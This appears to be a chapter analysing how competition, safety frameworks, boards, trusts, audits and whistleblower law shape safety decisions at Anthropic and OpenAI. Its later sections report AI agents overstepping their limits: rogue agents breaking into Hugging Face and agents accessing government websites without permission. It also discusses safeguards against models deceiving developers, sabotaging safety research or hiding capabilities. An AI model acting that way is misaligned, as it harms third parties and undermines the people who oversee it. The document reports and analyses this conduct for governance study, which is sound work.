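In its original policy, Anthropic (2023) set out safety levels loosely modelled on the US government's rules for handling dangerous germs. More capable models needed stricter safeguards. If Anthropic became able to build a model before it had the required safeguards, it promised to delay the release or "pause the scaling", meaning stop making its models more capable. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

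In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that another company's having a dangerous model would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one, because that reasoning could lead to a "race to the bottom". It could imagine substantially loosening its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic wrote that it was adopting its rules "unilaterally" and called the promise to pause perhaps their most notable feature.

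| Version | When Anthropic would pause or delay | How rivals could affect its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever it lacked the safeguards for a model's safety level | Not at all, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.2, May 2025 | If it lacked the security needed to train a model that capable | It might lower them if a rival crossed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
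| 3.0, February 2026 | If it had a clear lead in building a very powerful model, or if all its close rivals had strong safeguards and it did not | It would adopt some of the strictest ones only if rivals did, or if it had a clear lead |

Williams and Freund traced the broader exception in version 2.2 to the policy's second version, which took effect in October 2024. Anthropic reasoned that if a rival was already creating serious danger, Anthropic's own models would add only a little more. It promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act if it ever used the exception. Anthropic had therefore made its rules depend on its rivals sixteen months before it dropped the promise to pause. But the exception was in a footnote, and many people still believed that promise was binding.

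In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic made this dependence explicit, explaining the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, which means it gave up the promise because of pressure it expected. According to Firstpost, Anthropic also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

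Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons that had less to do with rivals. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but the results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Some of the strictest safeguards also seemed impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND had concluded that nobody could yet protect a model against the most capable government hackers, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

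### Promises that depend on rivals

A promise that depends on what other people do can work well, as it could for the ten engineers who would each refuse only if enough others did. Anthropic's new promises are also conditional, but their conditions are hard to meet. The company will match its competitors' overall safety, and delay its models until it can, only if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model has contained the risk of catastrophe. If there were five such competitors, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of providing that evidence, the chance that all five would provide it is only about 33 per cent.

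Anthropic's other promise to delay applies when the company has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a comparable model, and lapses when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Neither promise applies if Anthropic is level with a careless rival. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams that know each other's capabilities take the fewest precautions when they are level.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguards, and it promised to report regularly on the overall risk from its models, including some it used only internally, and on why it had decided to continue.

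They also thought the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully replace a junior researcher at the company. It admitted that this ability was getting harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one.

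Anthropic may have removed the old threshold because it had found it too vague to be useful, or because the rule was about to become burdensome. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals. Anthropic published a report on that risk for Opus 4.6 anyway, which makes the second explanation somewhat less likely.

Competition is also a poor excuse for leaving out promises that would have been little burden to keep. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could have guaranteed a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of especially capable models. They also argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation to solve it. Mowshowitz was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thought Anthropic was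 basically giving up on hard commitments, although he appreciated its honesty about this.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would have to remain more careful than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

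These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's footnote, but they still let the least careful developer set the minimum. Suppose we could rate safeguards from 0 to 10, and OpenAI's were at 8 when a rival released a dangerous model with safeguards at 2. OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be more careful than its rival. Any other company with the same clause could then do the same.

The condition about overall risk is easier to meet when the risk is already high. If criminals can already get most of the help they want from one unprotected model, a second one adds little risk. Several companies could relax their safeguards in turn, each correctly judging that it had made little difference, until none of them could reduce the danger much by restoring its safeguards alone. Nearly everyone in the donation experiment behaved this way once somebody else had destroyed the donation.

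Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions even when the company doesn't use this clause. OpenAI requires its safety advisers to consider the risk from other companies' models whenever they judge whether safeguards are sufficient. If this led them to accept weaker safeguards, the public might never know that competition had contributed to the decision.

Other changes in the 2025 framework have less to do with competition. OpenAI stopped treating political persuasion as one of the framework's main dangers, saying it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm and needed solutions across society. It also moved "long-range autonomy", a model's ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, to a list of subjects for further research, because it thought people did not yet understand this danger well enough to track it as closely as biological weapons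 or cyberattacks. Within a year, long-range autonomy was the main issue in a dispute over whether OpenAI had broken its own rules.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as part of its effort to regain the lead in AI programming. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" risk for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* presents this as a precaution, because the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

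The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required against a model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its capabilities. Since January, a California law had required companies to follow their published frameworks, so OpenAI may have broken the law if the accusation was right. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

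The framework supports the Midas Project's reading better than OpenAI's, though not conclusively. It calls for a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model reaches High in any main category of danger, without mentioning autonomy as a further condition. But this rule appears in the long-range autonomy row of a table of "potential" responses, so OpenAI could argue that it applies only to autonomous models. On the Midas Project's reading, earlier models that OpenAI treated as High risk for biology should also have triggered the rule. Either OpenAI had always interpreted the rule more narrowly or it had been breaking it for some time.

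OpenAI admitted that the wording was ambiguous and used the safety report published with the model to explain what it had meant. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the company should have clarified the rule before the release. A company that interprets a vague rule only when it is ready to launch has a reason to choose the interpretation that permits the launch. People can do this without realising it, so the timing does not show bad faith.

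The dispute was also about the burden of proof. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and its safety advisers' judgement, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this ability, especially since an earlier, weaker model had already topped the rankings for completing tasks independently. If OpenAI had required such proof, it would have had to add the safeguards or delay the release.

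After the break-in at Hugging Face that July, Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. Nolan (2026) noted in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that the models involved had reportedly worked on their own for days. They were different models from GPT-5.3-Codex, so their behaviour doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong in February, but it shows how quickly a company can need a safeguard that it decided its rules didn't require.

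### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team.

The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it did not cover computing power that OpenAI acquired later. If the company's computing power doubled every year, 20 per cent of the 2023 total would be 2.5 per cent of the total three years later. OpenAI also never said how much of the 20 per cent it would provide each year, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was on schedule.

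Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team's allocation never came close to 20 per cent.

Leike's complaint suggests that products competed with safety research for chips. Pressure from rivals would intensify that conflict, but it could arise without any rivals. Company politics may also have mattered. In November 2023 Sutskever had joined the board members who briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive, which is unlikely to have helped his team. To separate these causes, we would need to know what the team asked for each month, who refused, and which projects received the chips instead.

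### When the companies slowed down

Despite these weakened and broken promises, both companies slowed their work in the summer of 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped the reinforcement-learning training of its latest models for two weeks. In this training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for succeeding. Hürriyet Daily News reported in *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* that smaller experiments continued, but the largest run OpenAI had planned was still on hold. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources to safety.

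On 7 August, OpenAI decided that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, at which the company's framework calls for a halt in development. After that decision and the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI partly halted development but let some work continue. This was less than the complete halt called for at the Critical level, but OpenAI had decided only that Astra might be at that level. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that some of the new protections went beyond the existing rules, which the company would also have to revise.

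The new protections included monitoring that added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covered, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon, but that the slowdown would delay later ones. The pause was therefore a smaller short-term sacrifice than it might sound.

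In September OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without permission. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that a week later the company delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised security concerns. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company was worried about unauthorised behaviour. In this case, a warning from staff reached the decision-makers, and they acted on it.

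On 2 September, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic, too, had temporarily paused some advanced training because of concerns about rogue agents. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause six months earlier. In April, responding to readers of version 3.0, it had clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. A promise is therefore neither necessary for a pause nor a guarantee of one. But a voluntary pause gives the public less protection, because the company decides when it begins and ends.

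These pauses are evidence against the strongest claim about competition, that it prevents any frontier AI company from slowing down. They fit better with Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms race when the risk is low and slow down when it is high enough to threaten their own profits. However, both companies paused only after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. By then the companies had customers to reassure, and OpenAI also faced questions from state attorneys general. A pause before any public incident, while rivals were catching up, would be much stronger evidence that concern for safety could outweigh competitive pressure.

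Some commenters suspected that the pause OpenAI announced in August was marketing, or an excuse for a training run that was going badly. The timing was awkward because OpenAI's revenue for April to June was $6.7 billion, against more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic, and some investors were disappointed. But this commercial pressure could also have been a reason to hurry, which would make the pause more impressive. Records of how the run was performing before it stopped would help settle this, but outsiders can't see them.

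### Who would gain from a slower race

By late September Altman and other industry leaders were calling for a slowdown, which could benefit almost any company in the race. A company that was losing ground would benefit if its rivals stopped pulling away, the company in front would benefit if nobody could overtake it, and any company short of money could spend less on chips. That an industry leader has a selfish reason to support a slowdown is therefore weak evidence of why they support it.

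The details of a proposed slowdown determine which companies it would burden most. A limit on computing power would restrict the companies with the most chips, while a company with more efficient training methods could keep improving its models. A limit on capabilities would affect the company with the best model first. Strict security rules would be hardest on small developers, which have fewer people to share the work. A chief executive could sincerely want a slowdown and still think the most reasonable version is the one that suits his own company.

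Anthropic recommended that, across the industry, independent bodies decide which companies must show that their models are safe and whether their arguments are good enough. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic already expected to meet its own recommended standard. Making that standard compulsory would therefore require little extra work from Anthropic and could require much more from less careful rivals. But the recommendations for more powerful models included security that Anthropic did not yet have and would not promise to achieve alone. Self-interest explains those recommendations less well, because they would burden Anthropic too.

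OpenAI's clause about rivals allows it to keep up with a less careful competitor, but does not oblige it to improve when a competitor becomes more careful. Anthropic promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguards if it could do so at a similar cost. This supports a race to the top, in which a careful company leads its rivals to adopt better practices, though Anthropic did not promise to delay a model until it had caught up. Companies had copied one another's safety measures before. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both adopted frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and Anthropic counts this as a success of its policy.

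### Competition or learning?

Barkett and colleagues' test is whether a company changes its rules after safety findings or after competitive events. The test gives no clear answer for Version 3.0, because Anthropic pointed to both. Anthropic stopped listing exact safeguards for future models because it had found such lists too rigid, which it could have learned without any competitors. It also made its promises to delay depend on what rivals do, which only competition can explain. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of dangers without giving a reason.

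Anthropic's statement that competition influenced it is good but not conclusive evidence, because blaming rivals for a broken promise is more comfortable than saying the promise became too expensive. If Anthropic is right about its motives, its policy describes the kind of leader who is hardest to classify, one who would slow down if rivals did. The company would then have knowingly accepted a risk that it would have preferred everyone to avoid.

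The direction of changes to a company's rules can also help show whether competition or learning caused them. Learning should sometimes make the rules stricter, while competition should mostly loosen them. If each change were equally likely to go either way, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that at least eight out of ten would loosen the rules. However, learning can also loosen rules if a company wrote its first ones cautiously because it knew little.

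Anthropic strengthened its commitments in March 2025 by adding new danger thresholds, but it also loosened two rules. In October 2024, after finishing one round of safety tests three days late, it extended the time allowed between rounds from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had led to rushed testing. In May 2025 it decided that its next level of security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, and it activated safeguards at that level the same month. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model anyway, and that the main danger came from large numbers of people using one without safeguards. Both explanations are plausible, but each change also made Anthropic's commitments easier to meet.

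Comparing companies is another way to look for the effect of competition. Anthropic and OpenAI had different leaders and legal structures, yet within about six months of each other both added exceptions to their safety frameworks for cases where a rival is careless. Competitive pressure may have led both companies to do this, but OpenAI may also have borrowed the idea, since many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. The evidence for competition would be stronger if companies with few competitors kept strict rules while those in close races relaxed them, or if a company that had relaxed its rules tightened them again after a rival fell behind.

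Anthropic's new policy could eventually provide such a test if its rivals adopted strong safeguards before it did. If Anthropic then delayed a profitable model until it had matched them, that would support its claim that competition had been the obstacle, whereas finding a new reason not to delay would make the claim look more like an excuse.

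## What boards, trusts and outside checks have achieved

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own safety frameworks, so they could easily loosen them. A company's legal structure is harder to change. Both companies have unusual structures that are supposed to let people with no interest in profit overrule investors.

### The legal forms

In an ordinary US corporation, shareholders elect the directors, who appoint and can dismiss the chief executive. Directors who keep sacrificing profit for safety can expect shareholders to replace them.

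OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders, whose directors chose their own successors. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, but the nonprofit's directors kept control. It also capped investors' returns at 100 times their investment, as Gadinis (2026) notes in slides for a law class. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get anything above that. A cap that high does little to discourage a reckless gamble, because investors could still become enormously rich if it succeeded.

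Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. According to its share prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's benefit. Directors may therefore give up some profit for safety, but they rarely have to. Delaware law protects their decision if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a choice that a sensible person might approve.

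Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and in a listed company they must own 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth. Many Anthropic employees may own enough to sue, but someone the company had harmed who owned no shares could not sue on this ground.

Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust and published in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that the trustees would at first choose one of five directors and eventually three. The trustees elect their own successors.

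| Company and period | Who chooses the directors | Who can overrule the people who choose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019–2025 | The nonprofit's existing directors | No investor |
| OpenAI since October 2025 | The OpenAI Foundation | No investor |
| Anthropic before its flotation | The Trust chose a majority, and shareholders chose the rest | A large majority of shareholders |
| Anthropic since its flotation | The Trust chooses a majority, and the founders' share normally decides the rest | The founders and employees, acting together |

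### Sam Altman's dismissal and return

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples.

Investors had no vote when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and it learned of the dismissal shortly before the public did. However, it could offer Altman a job, and it soon promised to hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

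The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't run OpenAI without its staff. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence* credits Microsoft and "an irreplaceable labor force" with his return. Replacing 700 employees would have been hard, even if each one might have been easy to replace alone, like the ten engineers in Kovarik's example.

Employees had a financial reason to sign. They had been about to sell shares to investors in a sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead after he returned. But OpenAI had grown very quickly during 2023, so many signers probably had few vested shares to sell. They still had unvested shares to lose, although Microsoft had offered to match their pay.

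Loyalty to colleagues and to OpenAI's mission could also explain the letter. The signatories said the directors had told OpenAI's executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Employees who believed that OpenAI was the most responsible developer would have found this alarming even if they had no financial stake. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed. He co-led the superalignment team, so a lack of concern about safety is unlikely to explain his signature.

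The directors also explained themselves badly, so employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation without details. Former directors have since described their reasons in public, and *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that some testified in 2026 that Altman had misled them. Fewer people might have signed if the directors had given this evidence at the time.

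These motives probably overlapped, and we can't separate them by counting signatures. Once most of their colleagues had signed, undecided employees had little to gain by holding out, and their managers could see whose names were missing. Comparing how quickly people signed would give better evidence. If money was the main motive, the employees about to sell the most shares should have signed first.

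It is also unclear whether the dispute was about safety. A law firm that OpenAI's new board hired concluded in 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings. Even so, the episode tested whether the directors could remove a chief executive they didn't trust, a power they would need if he insisted on an unsafe launch.

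The letter also shows that hundreds of employees can overcome a collective action problem in a weekend, so difficulty in coordinating does not fully explain why employees have not stopped launches that worry them. But in November 2023 the signatories had a popular leader to rally around, one clear demand, and another employer ready to hire them all. Employees who object to a launch usually have none of these.

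### Guardians who do too little or too much

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call people who can overrule investors for the sake of a mission "guardians". They found only one earlier company with guardians whose mission conflicted so sharply with its investors' interests, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that independent directors could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute that followed. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently.

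The directors had therefore harmed investors and brought about the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter argue that OpenAI's directors did the same, because Altman stayed while the directors and several safety-minded researchers left.

Critics of such structures more often worry that guardians will do too little, because the company needs investors' money and its employees own shares. Fried and Reiter agree that this is a danger but think guardians can also do too much, since they answer to nobody and have no financial reason to judge the consequences well.

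Two cases are too few to show how often this kind of oversight fails. They also don't show that OpenAI would have kept its safety researchers if the directors had done nothing, since Jan Leike's complaints about computing power had causes other than the directors' actions. The directors' secrecy may have mattered more than their independence. A board with the same legal powers might have succeeded if it had collected its evidence, consulted senior staff and prepared a successor.

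### OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and replaced capped profits with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company, and its Safety and Security Committee can veto safety decisions. In an agreement with Delaware's attorney general, OpenAI also accepted that the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when making decisions about safety and security.

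As written, this rule is stronger than the ordinary duty to balance interests. It could counter production pressure, because a committee that enforced it could not accept lost revenue as a reason to launch. But nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the company's board, so if the Foundation overruled that board, it would mostly be overruling its own members. Fried told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board himself and that its members were "probably not going to do anything crazy".

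The committee's power to stop a release wouldn't have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because it happened during a test. Committee members also can't veto a danger they don't know about. If they never learned of the on-call staff's decision of 27 June, structural secrecy would have kept them from using their veto without anyone disobeying them.

A real test of the committee would be whether it blocked a profitable launch that Altman wanted. The pauses and delays in 2026 did not show whether it would do this, because OpenAI's own leaders announced and defended them. After November 2023, the committee's members would also have to consider whether the staff would support them.

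Fried expects further pressure on the structure if OpenAI has trouble selling shares to the public at a good price because of it. He told Gioino he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI then asked the attorneys general to change the agreement.

### Anthropic's Trust after the flotation

Anthropic's Trust had a weakness that OpenAI's nonprofit lacked, because a large enough majority of shareholders could change or end it. Lawyers writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance described this as a check on the trustees, and said the required majority would grow as the company's technology became more powerful. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, argued that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* pointed out that most of the relevant terms were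 in an agreement Anthropic had not published.

Fried and Reiter thought this "kill switch" made the structure more workable, because trustees who could lose their positions would avoid extreme decisions. But they acknowledged that it also made the Trust less able to protect the public. A trustee who expects investors to end the Trust over a long pause may never ask for one, and outsiders would see no conflict.

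The IPO in November 2026 changed who could use such a power. Anthropic had planned to give its founders extra votes to protect them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the five kinds of shares in the prospectus.

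| Class | Who holds it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Casts at most 49.9 per cent of general votes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes only on certain limited matters |
| F | The seven founders, through one share | Casts 50.1 per cent of general votes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Has no vote unless the law requires one |
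| T | The Trust, through one share | Elects and removes a majority of directors |

The founders decide by majority how to use their share. If they can't reach a majority, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. The share lapses if the group that holds it has fewer than three founders for 90 days, whereas the Trust's share has no expiry date.

Public shareholders therefore can't elect a board that would abandon safety for profit. But Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and they are the people the Trust is most likely to need to restrain.

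Employees' votes could help or harm safety. Their Class E shares have no financial value, but most employees also own ordinary shares or options. If the trustees wanted a long pause, the employees voting on whether to overrule them could lose a lot of money from it. But founders who wanted to remove a cautious Trust would need the support of a workforce that includes many people worried about AI. In November 2023 OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to influence who ran the company, while Anthropic's staff have a formal vote on at least some of the same questions.

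*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the Trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees can give advice, but their main power is to choose directors. To stop a launch, they would have to persuade the directors they had appointed, or replace them. That is probably too slow to stop a launch planned for next week, but it could change who runs the company over several years.

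The trustees have not always used even this power. In early October 2026 they were entitled to choose four of Anthropic's seven directors, but one of those four seats had been empty since May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Dario Amodei could break most ties. The Trust lacked a working majority because the trustees had not filled the fourth seat.

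Trustees also need to recognise a danger before they can act on it. In October 2026 the four serving trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former central banker Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thought they looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Their varied backgrounds may make them less likely to share the optimism of Anthropic's staff, but they depend on that staff to explain what the models can do.

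Gadinis wrote in July 2026 that the Trust had never faced a serious test. The public offering was not one, because the founders and trustees both supported it.

### What shareholders and suppliers can still do

Shareholders who can't outvote the founders can still sell their shares. If this lowers the share price, it becomes more expensive for Anthropic to raise money, and its employees' wealth falls. Before the flotation, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of the company's public benefit duty. The flotation also brought some useful pressure, because a listed company must publish far more about its finances and risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them, including about safety.

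Computing contracts may restrict Anthropic more than shareholders do. Mowshowitz put its commitments at roughly $800 billion and its cash before the IPO at $131 billion. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the IPO and a private share sale alongside it. The cash and proceeds together would cover less than a third of the commitments. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue of about $17 billion, Anthropic would need around twelve years of sales to match the commitments.

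Anthropic therefore has to grow quickly to pay its bills. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. The chip supplier Broadcom agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion for equipment at 9 per cent interest, which Anthropic can add to the debt instead of paying in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount and deferred the interest, it would owe nearly $4 billion more after a year, whether or not it had paused.

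The company could pause training and still make its contract payments, because it could keep selling its existing models. It could also use some of the spare chips for safety research. But it would struggle to afford a pause long enough to lose customers, and neither the founders nor the Trust can cancel the contracts by a vote. The leaders who signed them knew this. If they later say their commitments left them no choice, that will be only partly true, because they chose to make those commitments in 2026.

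### Auditors and reviewers

More than a hundred researchers, including some at frontier AI companies, contributed to a report led by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (July 2026). They concluded that companies could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods, but needed stronger incentives and more accountability to use them. Outside reviewers could supply some of that accountability.

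*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposed that independent reviewers check whether a company follows its own framework. By then Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had promised to commission such reviews. The reviews could reduce structural secrecy, because employees sometimes tell reviewers things they haven't told senior managers, and the reviewers report directly to the board. They could also reduce the pressure of competition. Anthropic's promise to match its rivals' safety applies only if it has strong evidence about all of them, which independent reviews might provide.

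A compliance review is less useful against normalisation of deviance. A reviewer who checked whether NASA had followed its rules on the O-rings would have found the signed waivers and concluded that it had. Someone also has to assess whether the rules are good enough, which Homewood and colleagues treat as a separate kind of review. Compliance is also harder to judge when the rules are vague. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a reviewer would have had to decide what OpenAI's framework meant before deciding whether the company had followed it.

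Employees may also censor themselves because they fear retaliation from managers or colleagues, worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement, or doubt that speaking up will change anything. Homewood and colleagues cite evidence that people may lie as a group when they share a reward, and suggest that a rising company valuation could be such a reward. Company lawyers also have reason to be cautious, because a review that proves managers knew of a danger could help someone sue.

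The way reviewers collect information can greatly affect whether they learn of a violation. Suppose 20 of a company's 5,000 employees know that it has broken a rule. A reviewer who interviews 50 employees at random has an 18 per cent chance of meeting any of the 20, and about a 10 per cent chance of being told if each would keep quiet half the time. If all 20 can contact the reviewer anonymously, and each has a 10 per cent chance of doing so, the reviewer will hear from at least one of them 88 per cent of the time. That assumes they decide independently. The chance is lower if each expects another to report it, as in the volunteer's dilemma.

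Reviewers can be biased too, because the company usually pays them and they want to be hired again. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommended that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from a job in the industry. The paper also found that AI companies face less rigorous outside scrutiny than makers of consumer products or food, and can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published. For example, OpenAI set the limits of METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, so the investigation left out earlier decisions by OpenAI's staff.

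Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. Auditors at the lowest level, which was the best that companies offered at the time, rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors at the highest level could rule out serious deception, but nobody yet knows how to do this at a frontier AI company. The researchers recommended that the leading companies soon move to the second level, at which auditors see more private information and examine the whole company instead of a single model.

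Auditors who could see how OpenAI divided its computing power could have checked every few months whether it was keeping its promise to the superalignment team. Auditors with access to governance records and staff could also help distinguish between the three explanations by finding out who knew about a danger and what they did. Anthropic has agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which may eventually show how much auditors can learn from such access.

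### Protection for whistleblowers

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), requested by California's governor, recommended legal protection for whistleblowers as a way to find out what companies don't publish. In September 2025, the governor signed SB 53, which protects whistleblowers and requires companies to follow their published safety frameworks.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has prohibited frontier AI companies from punishing certain employees who report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The largest companies must also provide an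 anonymous internal channel and share its reports with directors and senior executives at least quarterly.

This channel directly addresses structural secrecy. In 1986 Arnold Aldrich never heard about the engineers' objections because Lawrence Mulloy thought the matter was settled. Under a rule like California's, an engineer could have sent the objection past Mulloy to the people in charge. But a quarterly report would have arrived long after the launch. It could also have come too late at OpenAI, where about three weeks passed between the alert of 27 June and the discovery that agents had broken into Hugging Face.

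The law's special protections also cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who trains models, or a salesperson who sees how customers misuse them, may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects reports of illegal conduct, but a company could do many dangerous things legally.

In the volunteer's dilemma, legal protection makes total silence much less likely because it reduces the harm of speaking up. But a lawsuit can only compensate someone for losing a job, not for the years the case takes or for colleagues who no longer trust them. The law also can't help when nobody is worried. OpenAI's testers could have reported that GPT-4o seemed slightly "off", but this would hardly have counted as a danger of catastrophe.

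Outsiders can sometimes invoke SB 53 without any employee's testimony, as the Midas Project did over GPT-5.3-Codex by comparing published documents. But the law's penalties are small, with a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's sales.

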